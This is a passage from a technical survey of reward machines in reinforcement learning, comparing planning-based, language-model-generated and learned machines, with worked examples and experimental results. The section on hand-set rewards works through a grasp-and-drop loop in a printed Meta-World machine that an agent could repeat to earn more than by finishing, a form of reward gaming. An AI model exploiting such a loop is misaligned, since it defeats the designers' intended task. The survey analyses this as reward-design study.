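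Suppose the agent stands in a corridor. Iron is 2 squares to its left. Grass is 1 square to its right, wood is 4, the toolshed is 5 and the factory is 6.

| Machine built from | Best route it rewards | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| one sequential plan (wood, iron, factory) | wood, iron, factory | 18 |
| one partial-order plan for an iron bridge | iron, wood, factory | 10 |
| all partial-order plans | grass, wood, toolshed | 5 |

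An agent can learn an optimal policy for the first machine and still take more than three times as long as necessary. The iron bridge might be quicker from another starting point, so no single plan is always best.

A maximally permissive reward machine includes every partial-order plan for the goal. The algorithm finds these plans and lists every action sequence they allow. It then creates a machine state for each way a sequence can begin, plus one for the goal. The bridge task needs nine machine states, compared with four for a single sequential plan. The agent gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal.

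Varricchione and colleagues prove that, from every environment state, the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any one partial-order plan. The best policy for a partial-order plan is in turn at least as good as the best one for any single sequence the plan allows. Both results hold because every policy that completes the task under the stricter machine also completes it under the more permissive one.

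According to a second theorem, an optimal policy for the permissive machine reaches the goal as fast as any policy for the task itself, provided the planning description is adequate. A description is adequate if some fastest way of reaching the goal passes through all the steps of one of the plans, in order. If the designer forgot that grass can be used for bridges, the description would be inadequate wherever the rope bridge is faster, and the agent could learn a slower route.

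The experiments used Q-learning on three tasks: building a bridge, getting gold, and getting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 × 41 squares, chosen so that the best plan depended on where the agent started. After 10 million steps, agents with the permissive machine had the highest median reward on all three tasks, followed by those with partial-order plans and then those with sequential plans. The curves pool all the single-plan agents, so they show an advantage over a typical plan, not over the best one. On one map, the permissive agent took 60 steps to get a gem, the same as the agent trained only on the gem plan. An agent trained on the plan for reaching gold by rope bridge took 63, and the one trained on the iron-bridge plan never finished.

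Agents using permissive machines also learned most slowly, especially on the gold-or-gem task, because they had more machine states to learn about. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of high-level actions. All the tests were in grids, so nobody has yet shown how the method performs in continuous control.

### Language models as a source of hints

Someone has to write a planning description in formal terms, whereas a language model can start from a sentence. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) present LARL-RM, an early system that uses the model's answer only as a hint. They prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as an expert in American traffic rules and describe how to turn right at a junction. They then used further prompts to turn the answer into an automaton representing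 event sequences that might earn a reward.

A separate algorithm then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits both this automaton and the rewards the agent has observed. If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rules out, LARL-RM adds the sequence to the prompt and queries the language model for a new one. After a fixed number of queries, the algorithm continues without an automaton, since such algorithms can also work from observed rewards alone. A bad automaton can therefore delay learning but not prevent it, provided that episodes are long enough.

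Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report 30% faster convergence on two small driving tasks, with five runs each. Without the correction loop, a wrong automaton could make learning slower than it would be with no hint. The researchers did not measure how often the model's automata were wrong.

### ARM-FM

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the entire machine, and the agent trains on it directly. From a task description and an image of the environment, the model produces the automaton, a Python function to detect each event, and a sentence describing what the agent should do in each machine state. A second model is instructed to check the draft for missing events, unpenalised setbacks and rewards that an agent could exploit. The first model then revises the draft, and a person can take the second model's place in any round.

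DoorKey is a task from MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. GPT-4o wrote this machine for it:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | the agent is carrying the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | the door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | the agent is not carrying the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | the agent is on the goal square | u₃ | 1.0 |

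On any other event, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The agent trains on the sum of these rewards and the environment's reward for reaching the goal.

The event detectors read the simulator's internal data. For example, the function for "the door is open" searches every square of the grid for an open door. Detection is exact if the code is correct, but a robot with only a camera doesn't have this data. The code can also contain guesses. In another task, the function for entering the goal room returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which is labeled an example check in a code comment.

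A language model converts the description of each machine state into a vector, called an embedding. The policy takes this vector, rather than a state number, as input along with the environment state. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns for one can carry over to the other, even if the two states belong to different machines.

### Hand-set numbers in machine-written rewards

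The rewards in these machines are plain bonuses and penalties, not potential-based shaping, so the usual guarantee that the original task's best policies stay best does not apply. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that those policies still stay best if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than anything the agent could collect without finishing. In DoorKey, picking up the key and dropping it again gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

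These conditions make finishing better than not finishing, but they don't always favour the fastest route. In the machine for KeyCorridor, a harder MiniGrid task, an agent earns an extra 0.25 for stepping on the purple door with the key before opening the red door. That bonus can make a detour to the purple door worthwhile if a shorter route to the red door exists.

As printed, the machine for Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, does not satisfy the conditions. Moving near the object earns 0.2 and grasping it earns 0.4. Dropping it subtracts only 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state, where the agent can earn the 0.2 again. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping gains 0.2. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0, while a successful run without looping collects at most 2.9 from the machine (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5), plus the task's own reward. The paper does not report agents exploiting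 this loop. A standard graph algorithm could have found it before training.

The printed machine for the Minecraft-like task also contains an error. Its stages are wood, stone, iron and diamond, but it lists all four rewards as transitions out of the first stage. As printed, the machine could only ever give the reward for wood. The trained agent collected all four, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed version.

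People also had to intervene for some tasks. In one MiniGrid task, the model did not account for the agent dropping the key. For KeyCorridor, it gave too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding progress through doors and rooms. On Meta-World, agents learned to grasp the object and then not move it, so a person rescaled the rewards for some events. The model's choice of events needed no changes there, but someone had to tune the reward sizes by hand, as in a weighted-sum reward.

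### Results with ARM-FM

All the training results come from three random seeds, and the paper presents most of them as learning curves without exact figures.

In MiniGrid, DQN with the generated machine earned more reward than the baselines at every size of DoorKey, both on fixed maps and on maps that changed every episode. The baselines were plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations, and ReAct, in which a language model chooses the actions itself. On three harder tasks, DQN with the machine reached nearly perfect reward, while the baselines made no progress. A reward from the vision-language model CLIP, which scored how well the screen image matched a written description of the goal, also failed.

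In Craftium, a Minecraft-like 3D world, the agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond, but the environment rewards only the diamond. PPO with the reward machine, which nobody corrected for this task, learned to complete the whole sequence within 10 million steps, while PPO alone made almost no progress.

None of these baselines used a hand-written machine or hand-written intermediate rewards, so the results show that the generated machines help a great deal when rewards are sparse, but not how they compare with machines written by an expert.

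**Meta-World** is the continuous-control test, with SAC as the learner. The five tasks were assembly, bin-picking, pick-and-place, placing a puck on a shelf, and pushing a box with a stick. Meta-World comes with hand-engineered dense rewards, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced them with a sparse reward. An agent trained on the sparse reward plus the machine's reward had higher success rates on most tasks than one trained on the sparse reward alone. In the appendix, tuning the learner's settings more carefully raised success on the shelf task to a high level, and an exploration bonus improved results on most tasks. The paper does not test the machine against the original dense rewards, so it leaves open whether a generated machine can replace a hand-tuned weighted sum.

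In XLand-MiniGrid, one agent learned up to ten tasks at once. Without the machines, its success rate fell as the number of tasks grew. It also fell quickly when the agent had only the embeddings. With only the machines' rewards, the agent learned something but could not tell which stage it was in. With both, it still did well on ten tasks. The ablation shows that the agent needs to know the machine state, as the theory predicts. No agent received a simple state number, so the ablation does not show whether a language embedding works better than one.

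The embeddings do allow a different kind of transfer. After training on two tasks, an agent solved a new task that combined their sub-goals, without further training. The paper demonstrates this with individual examples, not with a success rate over many new tasks.

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) pursue similar generalisation without a language model. Their system generates machines at random and alters those the agent can still learn most from. The policy receives an encoding of the machine's graph instead of a description in words. Agents trained this way did far better than those trained on purely random combinations of tasks and maps, most of which were unsolvable.

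### How often the machines are right

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also asked open models of various sizes from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families to write reward machines, event detectors and descriptions for 1,000 XLand tasks. Larger models were right more often, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing the code to detect events. The paper shows the scores only as a graph. The ranking by size is plausible, but the error rates depend on unchecked judgments of correctness by another Qwen model.

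Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *RM-VLM*. They gave Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, 12 tasks in three environments, such as "Open both the drawer and the window" or visiting six objects in a certain order of colours. The model wrote the machine for each task ten times. A program then checked whether each version accepted the same shortest successful sequences of labels, up to 15 steps long, as a machine written by an expert.

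| Environment | Experts' propositions, task split into parts | Experts' propositions, machine in one piece | Model's own propositions, task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid (gridworld) | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| OGBench-Scene (robot arm) | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup (3D room) | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Total | 120 of 120 | 87 of 120 | 114 of 120 |

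The prompt made a large difference. When the model had to write a machine in one piece, it failed every time on the three robot-arm tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, including the drawer and window. With the other prompt, it wrote a small machine for each independent part of the task, and software combined them much as Camacho and colleagues combine automata, so the model never had to list the possible orders itself.

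The model made a few more errors when it also chose the propositions. The check is slightly less certain here, because the same model translated its propositions into the experts' vocabulary before the comparison.

These figures cover only the writing of machines for tasks that can be stated in a sentence. Parac and colleagues trained their policies on the experts' machines, so errors in the generated machines did not affect the policies' success rates. All six failures with the model's own propositions were malformed machines, such as those where a single label led to two different states. A program can detect that fault before training and prompt the model again. It cannot detect a well-formed machine for the wrong task without an expert's version for comparison, but splitting the task produced no such machines in 240 attempts.

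## 2019: learning a machine from traces to serve as memory

The methods so far need someone to describe the task in logic, as planning actions or in a sentence. In 2019, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues removed that requirement in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. The agent builds a machine from records of its own experience and uses the machine's states to remember things it can no longer see. The environment supplies the rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the agent doesn't need the machine to compute them. The method is called LRM (learned reward machine), and a longer paper, *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), adds better ways to search for the machine.

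### The cookie domain

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation o, with probability ω(o | s), instead of the state s itself. Two different states can produce the same observation.

The running example in both papers is the cookie domain, a small grid in which a hallway connects three rooms. There is no cookie at the start. Pressing a button in the orange room makes one appear at random in the green or blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random in one of the same two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in.

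The hallway makes this hard. It looks the same whether the agent has just pressed the button, found the blue room empty or eaten, but the best next move is different in each case.

The designer still supplies the event detectors for seven propositions: one for each of the four areas, one for a cookie in the same room, one for having just pressed the button and one for having just eaten.

### What makes a machine good

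Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three criteria for choosing a machine.

The first is to take the smallest machine that reproduces the reward. Several methods for fully observable tasks do this, but in the cookie domain it gives a machine with a single state, which outputs 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise. Its rewards are always correct, but its state never changes, so an agent in the hallway learns nothing from it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) proves the same for a task with a hidden trap on the left or the right. A one-state machine gives every reward correctly, although the agent has to remember which side it fell on.

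The second criterion is to choose the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. A machine needs only three states to meet it: "press the button", "try the blue room" and "try the green room". But comparing machines this way requires finding the best policy for each, which is far too slow when there are many candidates.

LRM uses the third criterion, which is that the machine's state should help predict what the agent will observe next. This takes four states:

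| State | Where the cookie is | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | nowhere | the agent presses the button | u₁ |
| u₁ | green or blue room | it sees the cookie in the green room, or finds the blue room empty | u₂ |
| u₁ | green or blue room | it sees the cookie in the blue room, or finds the green room empty | u₃ |
| u₂ | green room | it eats the cookie | u₀ |
| u₃ | blue room | it eats the cookie | u₀ |

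Pressing the button in u₂ or u₃ returns the machine to u₁. If the cookie is equally likely to appear in either room, the probability that an agent entering the green room will see it is 0 in u₀, ½ in u₁, 1 in u₂ and 0 in u₃.

The three-state machine in effect merges u₁ and u₃. The agent should try the blue room in both cases, so merging them doesn't reduce the reward, but it makes the predictions worse.

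### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state makes the rest of the history irrelevant to prediction. For every history that any policy could produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

where xₜ is the machine state at step t. The four-state machine satisfies this condition and the other two do not.

**A perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs.** A belief is a probability for each possible state of the environment, given everything observed so far. An agent that knows the environment's probabilities can update its belief after each step with Bayes' rule. The proof gives the machine one state per belief and one proposition for every pair of action and observation, so the machine's transitions can carry out the Bayes updates. In the cookie domain, the agent can have only four beliefs about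 the cookie, which correspond to u₀ to u₃. The theorem guarantees a perfect machine for some set of propositions, but not necessarily for the set the designer chose.

Noisy sensors can easily violate the finiteness condition. In an example from Malegaonkar and colleagues, the agent must guess a hidden coin and can first peek at it any number of times. If each peek is right 80% of the time, heads is 80% likely after one peek showing heads, 94% after two and 98% after three. Each further peek showing heads produces a new belief. They prove that no finite machine gives the right expected return for every policy in this task, and that for episodes of at most H steps the machine needs at least H − 1 states.

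**With a perfect machine, an optimal policy over pairs of observation and machine state is also optimal for the POMDP.** The pair (o, u) then predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full belief does, so the problem over pairs is equivalent to the problem over beliefs. Earlier work had shown that an optimal policy over beliefs is optimal for the POMDP. The agent can therefore learn on these pairs as it would on the cross-product.

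### The objective

To find a perfect machine, LRM predicts only which labels can come next. A more direct method would be to train a model for each candidate machine to predict the next observation, and keep the machine with the best predictions, but that would take a lot of computation, particularly if the observations are images.

Let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have followed label σ in the recorded traces while the machine was in state u. LRM looks for the machine, with at most a chosen number of states, that minimises

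Σᵢ Σₜ log |N(xᵢₜ, σᵢₜ)|

where σᵢₜ is the label at step t of trace i and xᵢₜ is the machine state after reading it. (The machine is in u₀ at step 0.) A step costs nothing if only one label has ever followed in that situation, and log 5 if five have. This is the log-likelihood, with its sign reversed, of a predictor that treats every label in the set as equally likely.

Write H for the hallway, O for the orange room, P for pressing the button, and B or G for the blue or green room, with + if it contains a cookie and − if it does not. Suppose the agent has recorded three traces:

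1. H, B−, H, G−
2. H, O, P, O, H, B−, H, G+
3. H, O, P, O, H, G−, H, B+

The table lists every situation in which more than one label has followed, using natural logarithms. All other steps cost zero.

| Machine | State | Label | Labels seen next | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | u₀ | H | O, B−, B+, G−, G+ | 8 | 8 log 5 = 12.88 |
| One state | u₀ | O | P, H | 4 | 4 log 2 = 2.77 |
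| Three states | u₀ | H | O, B−, G− | 4 | 4 log 3 = 4.39 |
| Three states | u₁ | H | B−, B+, G− | 3 | 3 log 3 = 3.30 |
| Four states | u₀ | H | O, B−, G− | 4 | 4 log 3 = 4.39 |
| Four states | u₁ | H | B−, G− | 2 | 2 log 2 = 1.39 |

The totals are 15.65 for one state, 7.69 for three and 5.78 for four, so the objective ranks the perfect machine first of these three.

With so little data, though, a machine can score better by fitting coincidences in the traces. Adding a fifth state for "found the blue room empty before pressing the button" lowers the total to 3.47, because the agent happened to visit the green room next in these traces. With more traces, the agent would sometimes go back to the blue room or on to the orange one, and the extra state would stop helping.

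Toro Icarte and colleagues state a theorem that if the traces become infinitely many and infinitely long, and the agent keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit minimises the objective. The theorem needs a further condition, because its proof relies on predictions from observations, whereas the objective measures predictions from labels. Suppose a robot circles through four squares with the labels a, b, a, c, and can see which square it is on. A one-state machine is perfect here, because the observation already contains all the information needed. But the label a is sometimes followed by b and sometimes by c, so the one-state machine adds log 2 to the objective at every a, while a two-state machine that records whether b or c came last adds nothing. When labels leave out things the agent can see, the search may use states to record them.

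The objective does not use rewards. If the learning method requires the machine to output rewards, as QRM does, LRM uses the average reward recorded for each machine state and label.

### Shrinking the data

An agent exploring at random may spend many steps in the hallway, each with the same label. LRM can compress a trace by deleting consecutive repeats. In the cookie domain, this reduced a million steps to about 49,000 labels.

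Compression creates a mismatch, because the agent will still meet repeated labels when it uses the machine. A machine trained on compressed traces might move from u₁ to u₂ on the first "hallway" and from u₂ to u₃ on the second. LRM therefore adds a rule that if a label leads into a state, the same label must keep the machine there:

if δᵤ(u′, σ) = u, then δᵤ(u, σ) = u

It also leaves the first label of each trace out of the compression, since the machine starts in u₀ without reading that label. With compressed traces, the machine can't learn anything from how long a label lasts. If a door opened after the agent had waited three steps, a compressed trace would not show how long the agent had waited.

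A prefix tree saves further work by storing the shared beginning of traces only once, since traces that begin with the same labels must put the machine through the same states. Traces 2 and 3 above share their first five labels, and all three share the first, so the tree needs 14 nodes for the 20 labels. The search then assigns a machine state to each node and weights the node's term in the objective by the number of traces that pass through it.

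### Four ways to search

The cookie domain has about nine distinct labels, so a machine with ten states has about 90 combinations of state and label. Each combination can lead to any of the ten states, which allows about 10⁹⁰ transition functions. The 2021 paper compares four ways of searching them.

Mixed integer linear programming expresses the problem as linear constraints over whole-number and continuous variables. Constraint programming allows more flexible constraints, so it needs only one variable per transition. Given enough time, both can prove that a solution is optimal. Local search starts from a random machine, tries every machine that differs by one transition, and moves to the best. When no change helps, it restarts from another random machine. Tabu search, the method in the 2019 paper, makes the same kind of moves but cannot return to the last 100 machines it visited, so it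 can keep searching from where it is when no change helps.

The test had 120 problems from three domains, with limits of five or ten states. Each method had ten minutes per problem on 62 processor cores. The integer and constraint programs ran on commercial solvers, and the other two methods were simple Python programs. These are the average costs for the cookie domain with up to ten states:

| Steps of experience | Labels after compression | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search | Tabu search |
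|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 487 | 233.3 | 204.6 | 206.0 | 204.5 |
| 100,000 | 4,943 | 3,197.0 | 2,713.7 | 2,658.9 | 2,696.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 48,663 | 30,709.5 | 28,366.8 | 26,461.7 | 27,092.0 |

Local search found or tied for the best solution on 85 of the 120 problems. Constraint programming did so on 60, integer programming on 38 and tabu search on 28. The exact methods were strongest on small problems, but LRM collects 200,000 steps before its first search, and local search usually did best at that scale.

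The gaps are smaller than they look. In the last row, local search's cost is about 0.54 per label, equivalent to choosing among 1.7 equally likely next labels, compared with 1.9 for integer programming. A small difference can still matter if it comes from a missing state that the agent needs.

### Learning the machine and the policy together

The full method alternates between using the machine and repairing it:

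1. Act at random for 200,000 steps and record the traces.
2. Search for a machine with at most ten states.
3. Train a policy on pairs of observation and machine state.
4. After each step, check whether the new label is in N(u, σ). If it is not, add the current trace to the data and search again.
5. If the new machine has a lower cost than the old one, switch to it and train a new policy from scratch.

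With only the three traces above, for example, the agent has never gone straight from pressing the button to a green room with a cookie. The first time it does, G+ is missing from the set for u₁ and H, so a new search begins. A search over a million steps took less than 2.5 minutes on 62 cores. Restarting the policy is more wasteful, because the agent loses skills that the change of machine did not affect, such as walking between rooms.

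### Results in three domains

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LRM in the cookie domain and two others with the same layout of rooms. In all three, the agent's moves fail 5% of the time.

In the symbol domain, the orange room shows one of three card-suit symbols and sometimes an arrow. The agent must go to the matching symbol in the room the arrow points to, or in either room if there is no arrow. It earns 1 for the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one. In the two-keys domain, two locked doors stand between the agent and a coffee. Each door needs a different key, the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the keys may be together or in separate rooms.

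The experiments paired LRM with double DQN and with a neural-network version of QRM. One baseline, double DQN without a reward machine, received the last ten observations. The other three were PPO, A3C (which trains several copies of the agent in parallel) and ACER (a related method with a replay buffer). All three used an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to carry forward from one step to the next. Every baseline also received the output of the event detectors.

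LRM reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain. In the two-keys domain, LRM with QRM did considerably better than LRM with double DQN. None of the baselines made much progress in any domain, though all beat random behaviour. The comparison favoured the baselines, because the graphs show the median of 30 runs for LRM but the best run at each point for the baselines, out of five runs for the double DQN baseline and at least 30 for the others.

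A comparison by Toro Icarte and colleagues suggests why QRM helped with the keys. They gave QRM and double DQN the same random seed and the same perfect, hand-written machine with seven states. After a million training steps, QRM solved the task in 83 steps and double DQN in 102. Early in training, double DQN kept walking into the second door without a key. It uses a single network for all machine states, so the reward for reaching the coffee also raised its estimates for earlier stages. QRM avoids this by using a separate network for each machine state, and all its networks learn from the same walks between rooms. Each learner was run only once, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement. QRM was also less stable than double DQN when tabu search supplied the machine, probably because it relies more on the machine being correct.

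The results show that a prediction objective can find useful memory where an LSTM trained on reward fails, but not that the LSTM was unable to hold the memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained PPO with several kinds of recurrent network, with and without a bonus for unfamiliar observations. In a task where the agent has to remember one object and later pick its match, the LSTM succeeded 50% of the time without the bonus, which is chance, and 98% with it, so it had lacked exploration. In another task, where the agent has to discover and remember an invisible path, the bonus raised the LSTM's success rate only from 14% to 17%, but it raised the rate of a newer network, GatedDeltaNet, from 17% to 63%. Standard A3C, ACER and PPO have no such bonus, so stronger baselines might have narrowed LRM's lead.

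### Why QRM becomes biased

QRM can safely update every machine state from each step only if the machine state has no effect on what happens next. Under partial observability, the machine state stands for hidden facts about the environment, which affect what the agent sees.

If the machine is in u₂ and the agent walks into the green room and sees the cookie, QRM would also use that step to update the Q-function for u₀, where no cookie exists. This would train that Q-function as if the green room sometimes contained a cookie, and the agent might go looking for one instead of pressing the button.

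Toro Icarte and colleagues use the prediction sets to block such updates. A step updates the Q-function for state u only if the step's label is in N(u, σ), meaning the label has followed σ in that state before. Seeing a cookie in the green room then updates the Q-functions for u₁ and u₂ but not those for u₀ or u₃.

This filter removes impossible experiences but does not correct the proportions of possible ones. Suppose the agent enters the green room 100 times in u₁ and finds a cookie 50 times, then enters it 50 times in u₂ and always finds one. Both outcomes are possible in u₁, so the filter keeps all 150 steps. The Q-function for u₁ then learns from data in which the cookie is there 67% of the time instead of the true 50%.

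### When possibility is not enough

Toro Icarte and colleagues built a small example where neither the objective nor the filter works. A cookie lies above the agent, and an invisible force pulls the agent down, so moving up usually fails. A button turns the force off or on. The best plan is to press the button and then go up.

A perfect machine for this task has two states, one for each setting of the force. The force makes reaching the cookie less likely but not impossible, so the same labels can follow in either state. Remembering the button therefore doesn't improve LRM's objective. Even with the perfect machine, every step taken with the force on would pass the filter and be used to train the policy for when the force is off. For a robot, a slippery floor or a weak battery could cause the same problem, since both change how often an action works without changing what can happen.

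LRM is also limited by its propositions. It can record only events that the designer's detectors report, and each added proposition can increase the number of labels and therefore the number of neighbouring machines that local search has to check. Like QRM and CRM, LRM assumes that the detectors are perfect. Later work, such as *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), addresses this problem.

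Nobody has proved the method sample-efficient either, as Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) note in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*. They class it among local optimisation methods, which tend to be efficient but lack guarantees of correctness. Random restarts would eventually find the best machine for the recorded traces, but with 10⁹⁰ candidates this could take impractically long.

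### Separating reward from prediction

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) solves the problem of the useless one-state machine differently, by learning two machines. In the paper's example, the agent needs a key to enter a locked room with a toilet. To earn its reward, it must visit the toilet and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest machine that reproduces the reward records whether the agent has visited the toilet, but not whether it has the key. A second machine, the transition machine, predicts the next observation from its own state, the current observation and the action, so its state must record whether the agent has the key. The policy receives the states of both machines.

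Their algorithm starts from a prefix tree and merges its states wherever the recorded outputs do not conflict. It learns the transition machine first and adds that machine's state to the observations before learning the reward machine, which would otherwise also have to account for hidden changes in the environment. On a 25 × 25 grid with 10,000 traces, leaving out this step increased the reward machine from 2 states to 15. With 1,000 traces, it had 218 states.

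On a 4 × 4 grid, the method took 3.9 seconds, while one earlier method based on integer programming took about 5,500 seconds and another based on hidden Markov models took more than 6,000. Wu and colleagues did not compare it with LRM, arguing that the speed and quality of local search depend entirely on its settings. Their method also requires a deterministic environment, so it cannot be used in the cookie domain, where the cookie's location is random and the agent's moves sometimes fail.

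## 2020 to 2026: learning the smallest machine that explains the observed rewards

Suppose an agent has recorded two short traces. In the first it collected coffee and then reached the office, which earned 0 and then 1. In the second it went straight to the office and earned 0. A machine with one state can't explain both traces, because it would have to give both 1 and 0 for reaching the office. Two states are enough:

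| Machine state | Label | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee | 0 | u₁ |
| u₀ | office | 0 | open |
| u₁ | office | 1 | open |
| u₁ | coffee | open | open |

If every reward is 0 or 1, each open entry has two possible values, so 16 two-state machines fit the data. In half of them, reaching the office without coffee also leads to u₁, so a second visit to the office would earn 1. An agent that relied on such a machine would visit the office twice and earn nothing, producing a third trace that rules the machine out.

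Several methods guess the smallest machine and then correct it. LRM rejected the smallest machine because it can leave out hidden facts that the agent needs to remember. That objection mostly doesn't apply when the agent sees the full environment state, because then only the reward depends on history.

### JIRP

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced JIRP, which learns the machine and the policy in one loop:

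1. Start with any machine as the hypothesis, and one Q-function per machine state.
2. Run an episode of QRM and record the labels and rewards.
3. Compute the rewards that the hypothesis gives for those labels. If they match the recorded ones, go back to step 2.
4. If they differ, store the trace as a counterexample and find the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace.
5. Make that machine the new hypothesis and go back to step 2.

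QRM updates the values for the actual machine state using the reward the agent received, but it updates those for all the other states using rewards from the hypothesized machine. If that machine is wrong, QRM learns wrong values until a counterexample appears. JIRP also can't help an agent find its first reward. Until the agent finds one, every trace fits a one-state machine that always gives a reward of 0, which has no stages to guide exploration.

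### The search as a satisfiability problem

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The basic version of JIRP uses such a solver to test whether any machine with k states fits the counterexamples. It starts at k = 1 and adds a state after each failure, so the first machine it finds has as few states as possible.

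Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, extend JIRP and write out the formula. It has three kinds of variables:

- d(p, l, q) is true if label l takes the machine from state p to state q.
- o(p, l, r) is true if the machine gives reward r for label l in state p.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in state q after the labels λ, where λ is the beginning of a recorded trace.

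The formula requires exactly one next state and one reward for every pair of state and label, and it places the machine in u₀ before the first label. Two more rules connect the machine to the data. If x(λ, p) and d(p, l, q) are true, then x(λl, q) must be true, where λl means λ followed by l. If x(λ, p) is true and the trace shows reward r for the next label l, then o(p, l, r) must be true.

With k = 1, the machine is always in u₀, so the first trace above requires o(u₀, office, 1) and the second requires o(u₀, office, 0). This breaks the rule that each pair of state and label has one reward. With k = 2, the formula has 24 variables, and the solver can satisfy it by putting the machine in u₁ after the coffee.

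With k states, m labels and r different rewards, there are (kr)ᵏᵐ possible machines. Three propositions allow eight labels, so five states and two rewards give 10⁴⁰ machines. A fourth proposition doubles the number of labels and raises the total to 10⁸⁰. SAT solvers avoid checking candidates one at a time, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

For their experiments, Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the solver with RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), the state-merging algorithm that Wu and colleagues later adapted. On the two coffee traces, RPNI can't merge the start of the prefix tree with the node after coffee, because reaching the office earns 0 from the start and 1 from the node after coffee. It merges every other node into the start.

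The result is a two-state machine that returns to u₀ after each delivery. The agent doesn't collect coffee twice in either trace, and RPNI sends any missing transition to a dead-end state with a fixed reward. The machine may therefore give the wrong rewards for the sequence coffee, coffee, office until the agent tries it. RPNI runs in polynomial time but doesn't always find the smallest machine, so JIRP's convergence guarantee no longer holds.

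### Keeping learned values

LRM trains a new policy from scratch whenever its machine changes. JIRP can keep part of what the agent has learned. It copies the Q-function of an old machine state to a new one if the two machines, starting from those states, give the same rewards for every sequence of labels.

Suppose the old hypothesis wrongly moved to u₁ when the agent reached the office without coffee, and the new one stays in u₀. If a delivery ends the episode, u₁ behaves identically in both machines. The agent keeps its Q-function for carrying coffee to the office and relearns only the Q-function for u₀.

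Xu and colleagues also collect counterexamples in batches and search again only every 30 or 100 episodes. Neither change affects the convergence guarantee.

### Why JIRP converges

Each hypothesis is a smallest machine that fits the counterexamples. The true machine always fits them too, so no hypothesis has more states than the true machine. Only finitely many machines are that size or smaller, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, so the hypothesis can change only a finite number of times.

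The last hypothesis could still be wrong about a sequence that the agent never produces. To exclude this, the proof requires the agent to keep taking random actions and the episodes to last at least

2^(S+1) × (M + 1) − 1 steps

where S is the number of environment states and M is the number of states in the true machine. If two machines disagree on any label sequence that the environment allows, they disagree on one no longer than this, and the agent will eventually produce it.

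For an office grid of 108 squares and a three-state machine, the bound is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps, while episodes in the office experiments lasted 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore offers no practical assurance that a learned machine is right.

### Results with JIRP

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP, with RPNI, in three grid-based scenarios. In the first, a car must drive to a destination and obey right-of-way rules: on an ordinary road it stops for exactly one step at each junction, and on a priority road it doesn't stop. The other two use an office and a Minecraft-like world, with four tasks each. The results come from ten runs per method:

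| Scenario | JIRP reached an optimal policy within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100,000 steps | near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 |
| Minecraft-like | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 |

In the driving run shown in detail, the learned machine differs from the true one but gives the same rewards for every sequence the car can produce.

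The baselines were a hierarchical learner and Q-learning with an extra bit for each event recording whether it has ever happened. The bits don't record the order of events or how often they happen. In the driving task, they stay on after the car's first stop and first priority road, so they can't show whether the car has just stopped at the current junction. Part of JIRP's lead may therefore come from weak baselines. The paper doesn't compare JIRP with QRM on the true machine, which would have shown how much performance JIRP loses by having to learn the machine.

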